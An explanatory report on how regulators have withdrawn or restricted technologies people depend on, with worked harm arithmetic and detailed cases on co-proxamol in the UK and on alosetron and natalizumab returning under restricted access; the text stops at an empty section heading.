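# How regulators have withdrawn beneficial but risky technologies already in widespread use

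## What withdrawing a useful but risky technology involves

Regulators and manufacturers sometimes withdraw a drug, device, chemical or piece of software after many people have come to rely on it, because it harms some of those exposed to it. Withdrawal also ends the benefits for everyone else, and often for the people being harmed. *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices* (Belkora, Fields and colleagues, 2023) describes one such case. In 2021, US veterans with sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the airway collapses during sleep, learned that the breathing machines keeping them well might be making them ill. The manufacturer recalled the machines, and replacements looked likely to take more than a year.

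Withdrawing a technology is the cautious choice when using it is more dangerous than going without it. The choice matters more when people must wait longer for something better.

### The vocabulary

*Withdrawal* means ending the lawful or supported use of a technology, at once or in stages. For example, the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, withdrew the painkiller co-proxamol by scheduling the cancellation of its licences for the end of 2007, according to its reminder to prescribers, *Co-proxamol withdrawal* (2007). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* uses "market withdrawal" for a much smaller step, a firm's removal or correction of a product over a minor violation or none at all, as when it rotates old stock.

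A *recall* is action on a product already sold. It can be a *removal*, which takes the product away from where people use it, or a *correction*, which deals with the problem on the spot through repair, new settings, new labelling or monitoring of patients. The US Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) gives the example of an insulin pump, where a recall may mean updating the software or collecting the pump. A recall therefore doesn't always withdraw the product, and people don't always have to stop using it. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that a recalled artificial hip does not always have to come out, because removing an implant has its own risks.

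Several arrangements can make a withdrawal easier for existing users. A *transition period* is a fixed time between the decision and the end of permitted use. The MHRA announced its decision on co-proxamol in January 2005 and gave patients until the end of 2007 to move to other painkillers. *Named-patient supply* allows an unlicensed drug to be supplied to an individual on the prescriber's responsibility. After 2007, doctors could prescribe co-proxamol this way for the few people who could not manage without it.

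*Grandfathering* bans new use but lets existing users or existing equipment continue under the old rules, though regulators tend to add new conditions. For example, under the federal rule in eCFR's *Authorizations*, US owners of electrical transformers containing PCBs, which are toxic insulating chemicals, may run them "for the remainder of their useful lives", but must register them and generally inspect them for leaks every three months.

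*Restricted access* keeps a product available only to listed users who meet set conditions. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, returned to the US market in June 2006 under this kind of restriction. Only enrolled patients could receive it, and only through registered prescribers, infusion centres and pharmacies, as the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explains.

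An *essential-use exemption* allows continued use of a banned substance where the use is necessary and no adequate substitute exists. The best-known version is in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty's member states set the criteria in *Decision IV/25*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). A use qualifies only if health, safety or the functioning of society requires it and no feasible alternative is acceptable on environmental and health grounds. Asthma inhalers with CFC propellants qualified for years.

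A *look-back* is a search for people whom a technology has already harmed, followed by correction or redress. US transplant programmes carried one out when they searched their waiting lists for Black patients whom a race-adjusted kidney formula had delayed, and corrected their waiting times. It differs from tracing everyone who owns a recalled product, which reaches users without identifying who was harmed.

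The *substitute* is whatever people use instead once the technology is withdrawn, which may be a rival product, an older method or nothing. *Withdrawal harm* is harm from losing the technology rather than from using it. A patient whose pain returns after a painkiller is taken off the market has suffered withdrawal harm, even if the painkiller was dangerous.

### Who decides

Regulators act on medicines mainly through the licence. The MHRA consulted for 12 weeks on the risks and benefits of co-proxamol before it announced the drug's withdrawal. Manufacturers can also act before the regulator does. The maker of natalizumab took it off the market in February 2005, after three patients in clinical trials developed a serious viral infection of the brain. The FDA put the trials on hold and, the following year, approved the terms for the drug's return.

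Manufacturers nearly always recall medical devices voluntarily. GAO counted 3,934 US device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary. Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 3,788 cases. In another 145, they recalled the product after the FDA told them it had found a violation, and the agency formally requested one recall. Congress gave the FDA power to order device recalls in 1990. The agency has used that power four times, none of them since 1992, to recall a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

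The term "voluntary recall" slightly overstates how much choice a manufacturer has. The FDA defines a recall as concerning a product that the agency considers unlawful and against which it would otherwise take legal action, such as seizure. A manufacturer that recalls a device is usually choosing the recall as less unpleasant than legal action.

The FDA hardly ever uses its procedure for ordering a device recall, but the law requires a comparison of harms as part of it. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, when the government finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it must order the responsible firm to stop distributing it and to tell health professionals and facilities to stop using it. The firm then has the chance of a hearing within ten days, after which the government can cancel the order or extend it to a recall. The recall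 cannot take devices from individuals, and it cannot take them from hospitals and similar facilities if officials determine that removal would be the greater health risk. This comparison applies only to the recall, not to the earlier instruction to stop using the device.

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes a recall strategy, which specifies how far down the distribution chain the recall extends, whether to warn the public, and how many recipients the firm will contact to check that they received the recall notice (from all of them to none). If the recall is meant to reduce a health risk, the manufacturer must report it to the FDA within ten working days. The FDA reviews the strategy, classifies the hazard, monitors progress and closes the recall.

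The FDA's supervision of recalls is limited. FDA officials told GAO that when a manufacturer begins a recall itself, they cannot make it adopt their changes to the recall strategy. They also said that they often skip reviewing progress reports and visiting sites to check on a recall because they lack staff. This matters to people who depend on a device, because a recall strategy should take into account the continued availability of essential products.

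### What the recall classes measure

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers products unlikely to cause harm. The agency also classifies devices themselves, but in that system Class III is the riskiest. In GAO's five years of data, about 9 percent of recalls were Class I, 88 percent Class II and 3 percent Class III. One Class I recall involved a heart pump whose catheter was piercing the heart wall, and one Class III recall involved a breathing circuit with the wrong expiry date on its packet.

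The class measures the hazard of using the product but not the hazard of being without it, so a patient cannot decide whether to stop based on the class alone. The FDA addresses the hazard of being without a device in non-binding guidance, *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016). The factors include whether "patients are better off if the device is or is not available", whether a substitute exists, and how long people will remain exposed.

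Two examples in the guidance, both Class II recalls, show how much the availability of alternatives can change the outcome. The examples are hypothetical or simplified from real events. In the first, an implant that cuts blood clots by more than 80 percent malfunctions in three reported cases after 3,000 implantations, with blood loss but no serious injury. No comparable product exists, and withdrawing the implant would cancel hundreds of operations, so the manufacturer leaves it on the market and sends out a warning with extra labelling. In the second, some batches of a home pregnancy test give too many false positives. Shops sell many alternatives, so the manufacturer has retailers discard the affected batches.

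### Counting the harm

The comparison becomes easier to follow with some arithmetic. At any moment during a withdrawal, each person is still using the technology, going without, or using a substitute. Each state has its own rate of serious harm. Multiply each rate by the time people spend in that state, and add:

total harm = (rate with continued use × person-years of continued use) + (rate with nothing × person-years with nothing) + (rate with the substitute × person-years on the substitute)

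A person-year is one person for one year, or four people for three months each.

Suppose 10,000 people use a device that turns out to be risky, and replacements reach 2,500 of them at the start of each quarter. Serious harms per 1,000 person-years are 2 with continued use, 5 with no device and 1 with the replacement. The number of people waiting is 7,500 in the first quarter, 5,000 in the second, 2,500 in the third and none in the fourth. Over the year, that makes 3,750 person-years of waiting and 6,250 on the replacement. Advising people to keep or stop using the device while they wait changes their rate of harm during the wait, but not these totals.

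| | Person-years | Harms if everyone stops at once | Harms if people continue until replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a replacement | 3,750 | 18.75 | 7.5 |
| Using the replacement | 6,250 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Total over the year | 10,000 | 25 | 13.75 |

Although stopping everyone at once appears more cautious, it leads to 25 serious harms, compared with about 14 if people can keep using the technology until it is replaced.

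If the device caused 8 harms per 1,000 person-years of continued use instead of 2, letting people continue would result in 30 harms among those waiting and about 36 in all. Stopping would still result in 25. The replacement row is the same under both policies, so stopping causes fewer harms whenever continued use is more dangerous than going without the device, which here means above 5 harms per 1,000 person-years.

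Faster replacement reduces harm under either policy and makes choosing the wrong one less harmful. With the original rates, if 5,000 replacements arrive at the start of each of the first two quarters, waiting falls to 1,250 person-years. Stopping then results in 15 harms and continuing in about 11, a difference of less than 4.

An average can also hide people who need different advice. The rate of 2 per 1,000 person-years might come from 1,000 users at a rate of 11 and 9,000 at a rate of 1. In that case, only the smaller group should stop using the device. Better still, that group could get the first replacements. If the first delivery covers all 1,000, everyone still waiting is at the lower rate, and the year's total falls from about 14 to 10 with no extra devices. The FDA guidance describes a similar case, a radiation machine that is unusually effective against some aggressive cancers but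 more likely than expected to damage healthy tissue in an identifiable group of patients. The agency accepts a warning about that group and leaves the machine available to the rest.

The comparison is only as accurate as the rates used in it, and when regulators have to decide, the rate of harm from continued use is often the least certain. A handful of complaints may mean that a fault is rare or that most cases go unreported. Some harms, such as cancer, appear years after exposure, so a one-year count would miss them. The comparison also counts a death and a survivable injury equally. Many of the people put at risk by an industrial chemical never used it, so the count has to include everyone exposed. Regulators still need to make the comparison, because a regulator who orders an immediate stop is already guessing what will happen without the technology.

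### The cases

The following cases come from medicines, medical devices, industrial chemicals and clinical software. In each, people had come to depend on the technology before the decision to restrict or end it, and there is a public account of how that decision took effect. The cases differ in whether users had good substitutes and in which mechanisms the authorities used, which helps the comparison. The software cases are most relevant to a much newer problem, the withdrawal of a *clinically embedded AI model*, meaning an AI model on which routine clinical work, staffing or other software has come to depend.

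The cases in this report are not a random sample. Withdrawals that go badly or end in court attract researchers and auditors, while an uneventful one may leave no record except a notice. Much of the evidence also comes from the UK and the US, where records are comparatively good. The cases can therefore show how a given mechanism worked or failed in particular circumstances, but not how often withdrawals do harm.

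## Co-proxamol: a painkiller phased out over three years in the UK

Co-proxamol was a prescription tablet for mild to moderate pain, available in the UK from the 1960s. It combined a weak opioid, dextropropoxyphene, with 325 mg of paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the US), less than the 500 mg in an ordinary paracetamol tablet. GPs prescribed it to about 1.7 million patients a year, according to BBC News' *Call for painkiller ban 'rethink'*, from January 2007. The patients who valued it most tended to have arthritis, chronic back pain or sciatica, and some had found that nothing else worked as well.

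In overdose, dextropropoxyphene slows breathing and disrupts the heart's electrical signals. The margin between a normal dose and a dangerous one was narrow, and alcohol made it narrower. Most of those who died did so before they could be treated in hospital. Some had taken too much by accident, and some had taken tablets prescribed to someone else.

The UK reviewed co-proxamol because earlier research had found 766 suicides involving the drug in England and Wales from 1997 to 1999, according to *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012). These made up about a fifth of all suicides by drug poisoning and 5 percent of all suicides.

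The Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the MHRA, had warned about co-proxamol as early as 1985, but doctors kept prescribing it widely. In 2004 the committee publicly asked for evidence on the drug's risks and benefits. *Withdrawal of co-proxamol products and interim updated prescribing information* (2005), the committee's letter to doctors, reported that 300 to 400 people a year were dying from overdoses involving the drug in England and Wales, about a fifth of them by accident. The committee had found no robust evidence that co-proxamol relieved pain better than full-strength paracetamol, and no group of patients for whom its benefits outweighed its risks.

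If the committee was right, co-proxamol had a nearly ideal substitute that was cheap, familiar and just as effective. The withdrawal was still difficult because many patients, and some of their doctors, did not believe the substitute worked as well.

### How the phase-out worked

The committee's letter of 31 January 2005 told doctors not to start any new patients on co-proxamol. Existing patients could continue until their next routine medication review, when the doctor would move them to something else, and doctors were to reassure them that they need not stop at once. In the meantime, the committee ruled out co-proxamol for short-term pain, for patients under 18, and for anyone who was suicidal, prone to addiction or likely to drink alcohol while taking it. Doctors were to tell patients who finished treatment to return leftover tablets to a pharmacist.

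With the letter came a ladder of alternatives for doctors to try in order. For stable long-term pain it ran:

1. paracetamol at full dose
2. ibuprofen instead
3. paracetamol and ibuprofen together
4. paracetamol with a different anti-inflammatory drug
5. a weak opioid such as codeine, added to a full dose of paracetamol or an anti-inflammatory
6. a trial of certain antidepressants or anticonvulsants, for pain that is more complex or harder to control

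The committee expected most patients to have found relief by the fifth step. It reserved strong opioids such as morphine and oxycodone for pain that was getting progressively worse, as in cancer.

The committee's letter allowed only 6 to 12 months for all this. The MHRA then extended the timetable to as much as 36 months to give long-term users more time, according to The Pharma Letter's *UK MHRA explains co-proxamol withdrawal*. Some manufacturers still stopped selling the drug well before the deadline. In July 2005, the Labour MP Anne Begg held a parliamentary debate on the ban, and the government conceded that some patients should still be able to get co-proxamol on a named-patient basis after the licences ended.

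By the end of 2007, there were two exceptions for patients who could not switch. Doctors could prescribe co-proxamol as usual until the MHRA cancelled the licences, and as an unlicensed medicine after that. The maker of the leading brand, Distalgesic, had agreed to keep producing it for unlicensed use. The MHRA described these patients as a small group who found it difficult to change or for whom alternatives did not seem to work. Its own advisers had failed to identify a diagnosis that would define the group, so each doctor had to decide which patients qualified.

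Prescribing fell by 70 percent between December 2004 and December 2005, according to *MeReC update on Co-Proxamol* (2006), a summary of a prescribing bulletin. Nearly all of the fall came in the first six months, and prescribing then levelled off at around 500,000 prescriptions a quarter. Most patients who could switch easily had apparently done so within the committee's original timetable, and the extra two years mainly served the rest.

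The phase-out also relied on each practice to keep accurate records. MDDUS's *Negligence in co-proxamol prescribing* (2009), a case study from an organisation that defends doctors against legal claims, describes a practice that stopped co-proxamol for a woman with depression who had twice overdosed on it. The practice left the drug on her list of repeat prescriptions, and she later obtained 100 tablets.

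### What happened to prescribing and deaths

Hawton and colleagues estimated the effect of the withdrawal with an interrupted time series analysis. They fitted a trend to national data from the 28 quarters before the announcement (1998 to 2004) and extended it to show what would probably have happened without the withdrawal. They then compared that projection with a trend fitted to the 24 quarters after the announcement (2005 to 2010). The analysis covered only deaths involving a single drug, with or without alcohol. Its suicide figures include open verdicts, which coroners in England and Wales return when they cannot establish whether the person meant to die.

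The method of estimating the withdrawal's effect matters because suicides with co-proxamol were already falling, from 261 in 2000 to 189 in 2004. They averaged 228 a year before the announcement and 51 a year afterwards, a difference of more than 1,000 deaths over six years. After allowing for the earlier decline, the researchers attributed only about half of that difference to the withdrawal.

Prescribing changed as follows, in thousands of prescriptions per quarter at the midpoint of 2005 to 2010:

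| Drug | Expected without the withdrawal | Estimated with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-proxamol | 1,018 | 482 | −53% |
| Co-codamol (paracetamol and codeine) | 2,762 | 3,402 | +23% |
| Tramadol (an opioid) | 1,207 | 1,440 | +19% |
| Paracetamol | 3,222 | 3,745 | +16% |
| Codeine | 591 | 648 | +10% |
| Co-dydramol (paracetamol and dihydrocodeine) | 1,014 | 1,074 | +6% |
| Dihydrocodeine (a weak opioid) | 643 | 580 | −10% |
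| Anti-inflammatories | 5,794 | 4,453 | −23% |

Prescribing of anti-inflammatories fell because of a separate safety scare about some of those drugs, which began shortly before the co-proxamol announcement. Prescribing of the other six drugs rose by 15 percent. Doctors mostly followed the ladder, but they also prescribed tramadol, which was not on it. Prescribing of strong opioids grew as well. In England, morphine prescriptions were 35 percent above trend, and oxycodone prescriptions rose from an average of 69,000 a year before 2005 to 527,000 a year afterwards.

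The estimates for deaths, again per quarter, were:

| Cause of death | Expected | Estimated | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, co-proxamol | 34 | 13 | −21 (−34 to −8) |
| Suicide, the seven other painkillers | 38 | 42 | +4 (−8 to +16) |
| Suicide, all methods | 1,129 | 1,140 | +11 (−81 to +104) |
| Suicide or accidental poisoning, co-proxamol | 40 | 15 | −25 (−38 to −12) |
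| Suicide or accidental poisoning, the seven other painkillers | 55 | 63 | +8 (−7 to +24) |
| Suicide or accidental poisoning, all other drugs | 336 | 420 | +84 (+28 to +141) |

Over 24 quarters, 21 fewer suicides a quarter comes to about 500, and 25 fewer poisoning deaths of both kinds comes to about 600.

Suicides involving co-proxamol fell mostly while the drug was still licensed, from 189 in 2004 to 52 in 2007, and then to 8 in 2010. *Effect of withdrawal of co-proxamol on prescribing and deaths from drug poisoning* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2009), an earlier paper covering only the phase-out, estimated 295 fewer suicides by the end of 2007, or 349 fewer deaths with accidents included. But the gradual timetable also kept the drug in use, and from 2005 to 2007, 299 people died by suicide or accident after taking co-proxamol with no other drug.

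The researchers found no significant rise in deaths from the seven other painkillers, individually or combined, but this does not prove there was none. Their central estimate of 8 extra deaths a quarter would mean about 190 over six years, enough to offset almost a third of the estimated 600 fewer deaths. The upper end of the confidence interval would offset nearly all of them. Suicides with these drugs rose from 168 in 2004 to 200 in 2006, then settled at around 150 a year. However, deaths from codeine and co-codamol had been rising since well before 2005, so the withdrawal may not have caused even this temporary increase. The withdrawal very probably saved a substantial number of lives overall, though the number is less certain than the round figures imply.

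Some substitution may have involved drugs other than the seven. Deaths from oxycodone alone rose from about 2 a year in 2001 to 2004 to about 8 a year in 2005 to 2010, with 15 in 2010. These numbers are small compared with the fall in co-proxamol deaths. Morphine is a bigger gap. Doctors were prescribing much more of it, but the researchers had to leave it out because death records cannot separate prescribed morphine from heroin.

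The largest increase in the table, 84 more deaths a quarter from all other drugs, is more than three times the reduction of 25. Hawton and colleagues link it to methadone and to benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), usually taken with other drugs. They also point out that coroners were increasingly describing deaths instead of giving verdicts, and that statisticians must class such deaths as accidental when the intent is unclear. Their explanation is plausible, since few people can have switched from an arthritis painkiller to methadone, but the study does not test it.

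Total suicides did not fall either. A drop of 21 a quarter is hard to detect among more than 1,100, especially with a recession starting in 2008, and the researchers could not check whether some people had switched to methods other than poisoning. They may also have missed part of the benefit, because they excluded every death involving several drugs, and co-proxamol was probably the cause of many of those deaths. Two of the researchers had given evidence to the committee that reviewed the drug, and they declared this interest in the 2009 paper.

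### The case against the ban

BBC News' *Painkiller scrapped over suicides* (2005) reported that charities objected on the day of the announcement, saying many patients would have very few effective painkillers left. Two years later Begg raised the subject again in Parliament with Howard Stoate, an MP and practising GP. They argued that co-proxamol was the best drug for some patients and that named-patient supply was a poor solution because it left doctors liable, a risk many would not take. Begg wanted the government to lift the ban for existing patients, a form of grandfathering.

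Her prediction about doctors was at least partly right. BBC News' *Drug restriction 'hits patients'* (2008) reported that after the licences ended, patients said their GPs would not prescribe an unlicensed drug. Jenny Purle, who had had rheumatoid arthritis since she was 13, could no longer get co-proxamol and was saving her last dozen tablets for the worst days. She was in more pain on a mixture of other drugs.

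To ease doctors' fears, the MHRA had taken legal advice on whether patients could sign a disclaimer. In reply to a freedom of information request, the agency explained that this would not work because a doctor who prescribes an unlicensed drug takes direct personal responsibility for doing so, which a patient's signature cannot remove (MHRA, 2009). The agency said that the case had "tested medicines regulation to the extreme" and that cancelling the licences while allowing exceptional use was the best balance available.

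Nick Bateman of the University of Edinburgh gave the most direct answer to Begg's proposal. He told the BBC that many of those who died were old, confused or vulnerable, and that often no doctor had prescribed them the drug. If so, letting existing patients continue taking it would have protected those patients but exposed others in their households to a risk that the patients could not accept for them.

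Officials overstated how many lives the withdrawal saved, though. The MHRA claimed in 2009 that it was saving about 300 a year, and NHS documents still repeat a later MHRA figure of 300 to 400. Hawton and colleagues' estimate works out at about 100 a year for England and Wales. The 300 to 400 figure is the same as the committee's count of all deaths involving co-proxamol before the withdrawal, so it would be right only if the withdrawal had prevented every one of those deaths and none would have been avoided without it.

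Neither paper by Hawton and colleagues measured pain, so there is an estimate of the deaths avoided but not of the harm to patients who lost the drug. The evidence that paracetamol works as well applies to the average patient, so a minority may have done better on co-proxamol. The substitutes also had risks. Rosemary Leonard, a GP who had sat on the expert panel behind the decision, kept prescribing co-proxamol to some patients. She told the BBC that the lives saved had to be weighed against a likely increase in hospital treatment for stomach problems caused by anti-inflammatories such as ibuprofen.

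### Faster withdrawals elsewhere

Ireland withdrew the same drug on a single date in January 2006. Corcoran, Reulbach and colleagues (2010) found in *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* that sales to pharmacies fell from 40 million tablets in 2005 to 500,000 in 2006 and to none by 2008. Compared with 2003 to 2005, the rate of hospital-treated overdoses involving the drug was 72 percent lower in 2006, 84 percent lower in 2007 and 94 percent lower in 2008.

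The fall in overdoses lagged behind the fall in sales, probably because people still had tablets at home. Corcoran and colleagues suggest that a national campaign to collect unused medicines alongside the withdrawal might have helped. There was also some substitution, with sales of similar prescription painkillers rising by 48 percent in a year and the rate of overdoses involving them rising by 44 percent. In absolute terms, that increase in overdoses was only a fifth as large as the fall in overdoses involving co-proxamol.

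In England and Wales, suicides with co-proxamol were 31 percent below their 2004 level in the first year of the phase-out and reached 72 percent below it only in the third. The comparison with Ireland is rough because the Irish figures cover nonfatal overdoses and the British ones cover deaths. Still, Ireland's abrupt withdrawal appears to have reduced overdoses about two years sooner. Corcoran and colleagues did not study how the withdrawal affected patients' pain, which was the reason for the UK's slower timetable.

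Sweden restricted prescribing of dextropropoxyphene in 2000 to 2002 instead of banning it. Corcoran and colleagues cite a 66 percent fall in sales there and a 62 percent fall in deaths, close to the UK's results during its phase-out. Restrictions alone can evidently reduce sales and deaths substantially if doctors follow them, but British doctors had not followed the 1985 warnings.

The rest of the European Union and North America withdrew the drug later. The European Medicines Agency recommended withdrawal in June 2009, and the process finished across the EU by September 2011. In 2010 the FDA told US manufacturers to stop production, and the drug left the Canadian market. PrescQIPP's *Reviewing existing co-proxamol patients*, an NHS prescribing bulletin from December 2017, summarises the newer evidence behind the American decision, which showed that dextropropoxyphene could seriously affect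 the heart's electrical activity even at normal doses. Until then the main danger had seemed to be overdose, so the finding weakened the argument for letting careful long-term patients keep taking the drug.

In France, where the drug left the market in March 2011, many patients seem not to have replaced it with a painkiller of similar strength. *Use of analgesics in France, following dextropropoxyphene withdrawal* compares painkillers dispensed in the Rhône-Alpes region in early 2009 and early 2012. Measured in units based on standard daily doses, use of the withdrawn combination fell from 29 to zero, while use of codeine, tramadol and opium-based drugs together rose by only 7. Total painkiller use fell by 14 percent. Either many patients had not needed a drug that strong or they were putting up with more pain, and it is impossible to tell which from dispensing figures.

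### The exception after 2007

Named-patient supply, meant for a small group of existing patients, has now lasted about six times as long as the phase-out, and its price has risen steeply. In 2008 Leonard's local health authority was paying £20 for a box that had cost 20p before the change. As other countries banned dextropropoxyphene, demand for the raw ingredient shrank and its price rose. By the end of 2017, PrescQIPP put the average price of 100 tablets at £164.55, compared with £2 for paracetamol, and annual spending in England and Wales at more than £5.8 million.

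Cost then drove efforts to end the remaining prescriptions, which had continued despite safety warnings. After the drug dropped off the NHS's standard price list, local health bodies wrote to GPs telling them to switch patients to paracetamol, according to Pulse's *GPs told by CCGs to find alternatives for co-proxamol prescriptions*. National policy also became stricter, and NHS England's current advice, reproduced in Croker's *Items which should not routinely be prescribed in primary care*, is to start nobody on co-proxamol and to take existing patients off it. Nobody makes the drug in the UK any more, so pharmacies must import it for each patient, at an average of £265 per prescription item in January 2022.

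For the remaining patients, this reversed what the MHRA had told them in 2007. Patients who had understood that they could keep taking co-proxamol if nothing else worked now had doctors under instructions to stop prescribing it. Officially the exception still existed, and ministers said in 2018 that they had no plans to review the drug's availability. PrescQIPP's leaflet for patients, *Patient information changes to co-proxamol prescribing*, includes a question about whether the MHRA had said that a small group would still need the drug, and confirms that it had.

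Even so, the Bennett Institute's *Co-proxamol*, which reproduces a 2025 letter from the Oxford research group to the *British Journal of General Practice*, reports that some doctors still start new patients on the drug and that hospitals also use it. The NHS spent about £2 million on it over the previous year, roughly half of what it cost in the last year before regulators acted. This comparison makes current use look much larger than it is. At the 2022 price, £2 million buys about 7,500 prescription items, whereas doctors in England and Wales would have written around 4 million prescriptions a year without the withdrawal.

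The letter also reports that more than 200 people have died of co-proxamol poisoning since the withdrawal. Hawton and colleagues counted 70 deaths from co-proxamol alone in 2008 to 2010, some of them probably from old tablets left in homes. The letter does not separate such deaths from those involving newer prescriptions, so its total does not show how many deaths to weigh against the relief that the exception gave.

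Named-patient supply was flawed because it had no list of eligible patients and no end date. Once the licences had gone, the rule against new patients was only advice, because the law let any doctor willing to take responsibility prescribe the drug. A closed register of people already taking co-proxamol at the end of 2007 would have kept the promise to them and stopped the group from growing.

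## Natalizumab and alosetron: drugs that returned under restricted access

Under named-patient supply, individual doctors decided whether to prescribe co-proxamol. US regulators used tighter controls for two drugs that manufacturers had taken off the market. Alosetron, for irritable bowel syndrome, returned under restricted access after two years, and natalizumab, for multiple sclerosis, after 16 months. Natalizumab's programme registered every patient, while alosetron's only compulsory register was of doctors. This difference affected how much anyone could learn about the risks.

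### Alosetron's withdrawal and return

Irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) causes abdominal pain with diarrhoea, constipation or both. It is not fatal, but severe cases can leave people incontinent. In February 2000, the FDA approved alosetron, sold as Lotronex, for women with IBS whose main symptom was diarrhoea. It based the approval on two 12-week trials with 1,273 women. The drug's benefit was moderate. The sociologists Abraham and Davis report in *Risk Management, New Drug Assessment and the adequacy of Health Protection* that 40 to 50 percent of patients improved on a placebo, and that the share was 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the drug.

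Two complications emerged once many more women were taking it: ischaemic colitis, in which reduced blood flow damages the intestine, and constipation severe enough to block or rupture the bowel. By 10 November 2000 the FDA had reviewed 70 serious cases, of which ten led to surgery and three to death, according to its *Questions and Answers LOTRONEX (LOW-trah-nex) Tablets*. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew the drug later that month.

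There was no transition period. Patients were to ask their doctors about alternatives, and pharmacies could dispense their remaining stock or return it. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, told patients who had written to complain that the agency had offered restricted distribution but the company had chosen withdrawal (*Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock*, 2000). A patients' group and the FDA then asked for compassionate supply, which the company ruled out for commercial reasons, according to Abraham and Davis. Patients therefore lost the drug for two years even though the regulator had been willing to leave it available.

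Thousands of patients protested the withdrawal of alosetron (Lotronex). Diana Hoyt of Atlanta took four anti-diarrhoea pills and put on a diaper so that she could speak for a few minutes to an FDA advisory panel in April 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panel, Amid Patients’ Pleas, Urges Clearing Lotronex for Sale*. Lawyers for people injured by the drug argued against its return, but the panel supported it and the FDA agreed in June. It was the first time the agency had let a drug return after a safety withdrawal. Victor Raczkowski, an FDA official, said there had been "a lot of pressure not to do it" and that strong demand from patients had decided the matter, according to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002).

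By then the reported harm had grown to 197 serious cases, 45 operations and four deaths, according to the FDA (2002), while newspapers reported seven deaths. The consumer group Public Citizen had opposed alosetron's return partly because nobody could predict which patients would be harmed next. Its *Letter on Dangers of Alosetron (Lotronex)* quotes an internal FDA memo, which warned that restricted distribution "will only decrease the number of patients exposed".

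The FDA limited alosetron to women with severe, diarrhoea-predominant IBS for whom conventional treatment had failed. Less than 5 percent of IBS is severe. The memo was right that restricting the drug could not identify the women at risk, but it could reserve the drug for those with most to gain. If the danger is the same for everyone, the drug is more likely to be worth the risk for the people who do worst without it.

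### Natalizumab's withdrawal and return

In multiple sclerosis (MS), immune cells attack the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. Natalizumab, a monthly infusion sold as Tysabri, keeps those cells out of the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of trial data, when the only other treatments were interferon and glatiramer acetate. Temple (2014), a senior FDA official, said in a talk in *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* that natalizumab cut the relapse rate by about 68 percent compared with placebo and had a strong effect on disability.

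Within weeks, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, learned that two trial participants had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection caused by the JC virus, which most adults carry harmlessly. PML is often fatal and can leave survivors severely disabled. Both patients had taken natalizumab for more than two years, together with interferon. After suspending sales in February 2005, the company reviewed its trials and found a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, but no further cases among 1,869 people with MS.

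Three cases in about 3,000 patients put the risk at roughly 1 in 1,000. Temple called this rate a "major uncertainty" because few people had taken the drug for more than two years and the risk might keep rising with time.

More than 40 patients came to the FDA's advisory hearing in March 2006, mostly to ask for natalizumab's return, according to Wray, in *PR View*. The family of Anita Smith, who had died of PML while taking the drug, opposed its return. The panel voted unanimously to bring it back but was divided over whether patients should have to try another treatment first. The FDA settled on wording that "generally" reserved natalizumab for people who had responded poorly to another MS drug or could not tolerate one.

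Patients' testimony helped both drugs return. It was good evidence of how much those who testified had lost and how much risk they were willing to take. It was weaker evidence about patients who were content with other treatments, and it could not include patients who had died. Abraham and Davis add that patient demand may not be independent of industry, and that manufacturers' demands heavily influence the conditions of a drug's return.

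### What the two programmes required

The two programmes put these checks between a patient and the drug:

| Step | Alosetron, from 2002 | Natalizumab, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | Enrols and declares that they can diagnose IBS and treat the side effects | Enrols and confirms the patient's diagnosis |
| Eligibility | Women with severe, diarrhoea-predominant IBS after other treatment has failed | Relapsing MS, with no other MS drug alongside, generally after another drug has failed |
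| Consent | Patient signs an agreement acknowledging the risks | Doctor counsels the patient and documents it; patient gets a written guide before every infusion |
| Supply | Pharmacists fill only prescriptions with a programme sticker | Drug goes only to trained, enrolled infusion sites and their pharmacies |
| Check before each supply | Patient sees the doctor for refills | Staff complete a checklist before every infusion |
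| Follow-up | Doctors report serious harm; patients can join a survey | Doctor evaluates the patient at 3 and 6 months, then every 6 months, and must reauthorise treatment |
| Patient register | None that was compulsory | Every patient |

Natalizumab's restricted-access programme is called TOUCH. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a slide presentation by FDA neurology officials Jones and Katz, describes how it works. If any answer on the pre-infusion checklist is positive, staff must hold the infusion, call the prescriber and get specific permission to go ahead. If the site fails to return the checklist, the manufacturer, with some allowances, stops sending the drug for that patient.

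Alosetron's sticker was easier to get around. In 2004, about 20 percent of prescriptions came from doctors who had not enrolled, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK Lotronex* (2004). Reminders and other interventions led about three-quarters of these doctors to enrol or stop prescribing, but new unenrolled prescribers kept replacing them. The FDA did not know whether patients of unenrolled doctors were in more danger. Alosetron's form probably also made the restrictions easier to avoid, since patients can take tablets home from any pharmacy, while a clinic has to give natalizumab infusions.

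The FDA's advisers had wanted more, including specially trained prescribers and a national database of patients. Larry Sasich of Public Citizen wanted only registered gastroenterologists to prescribe alosetron, and only to women who had already taken it without harm. Public Citizen preferred that the drug be supplied as a research treatment. It noted that about 3,000 patients had received the diabetes drug phenformin this way after its withdrawal, and about 1,000 the stomach drug cisapride.

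### What happened to alosetron's users

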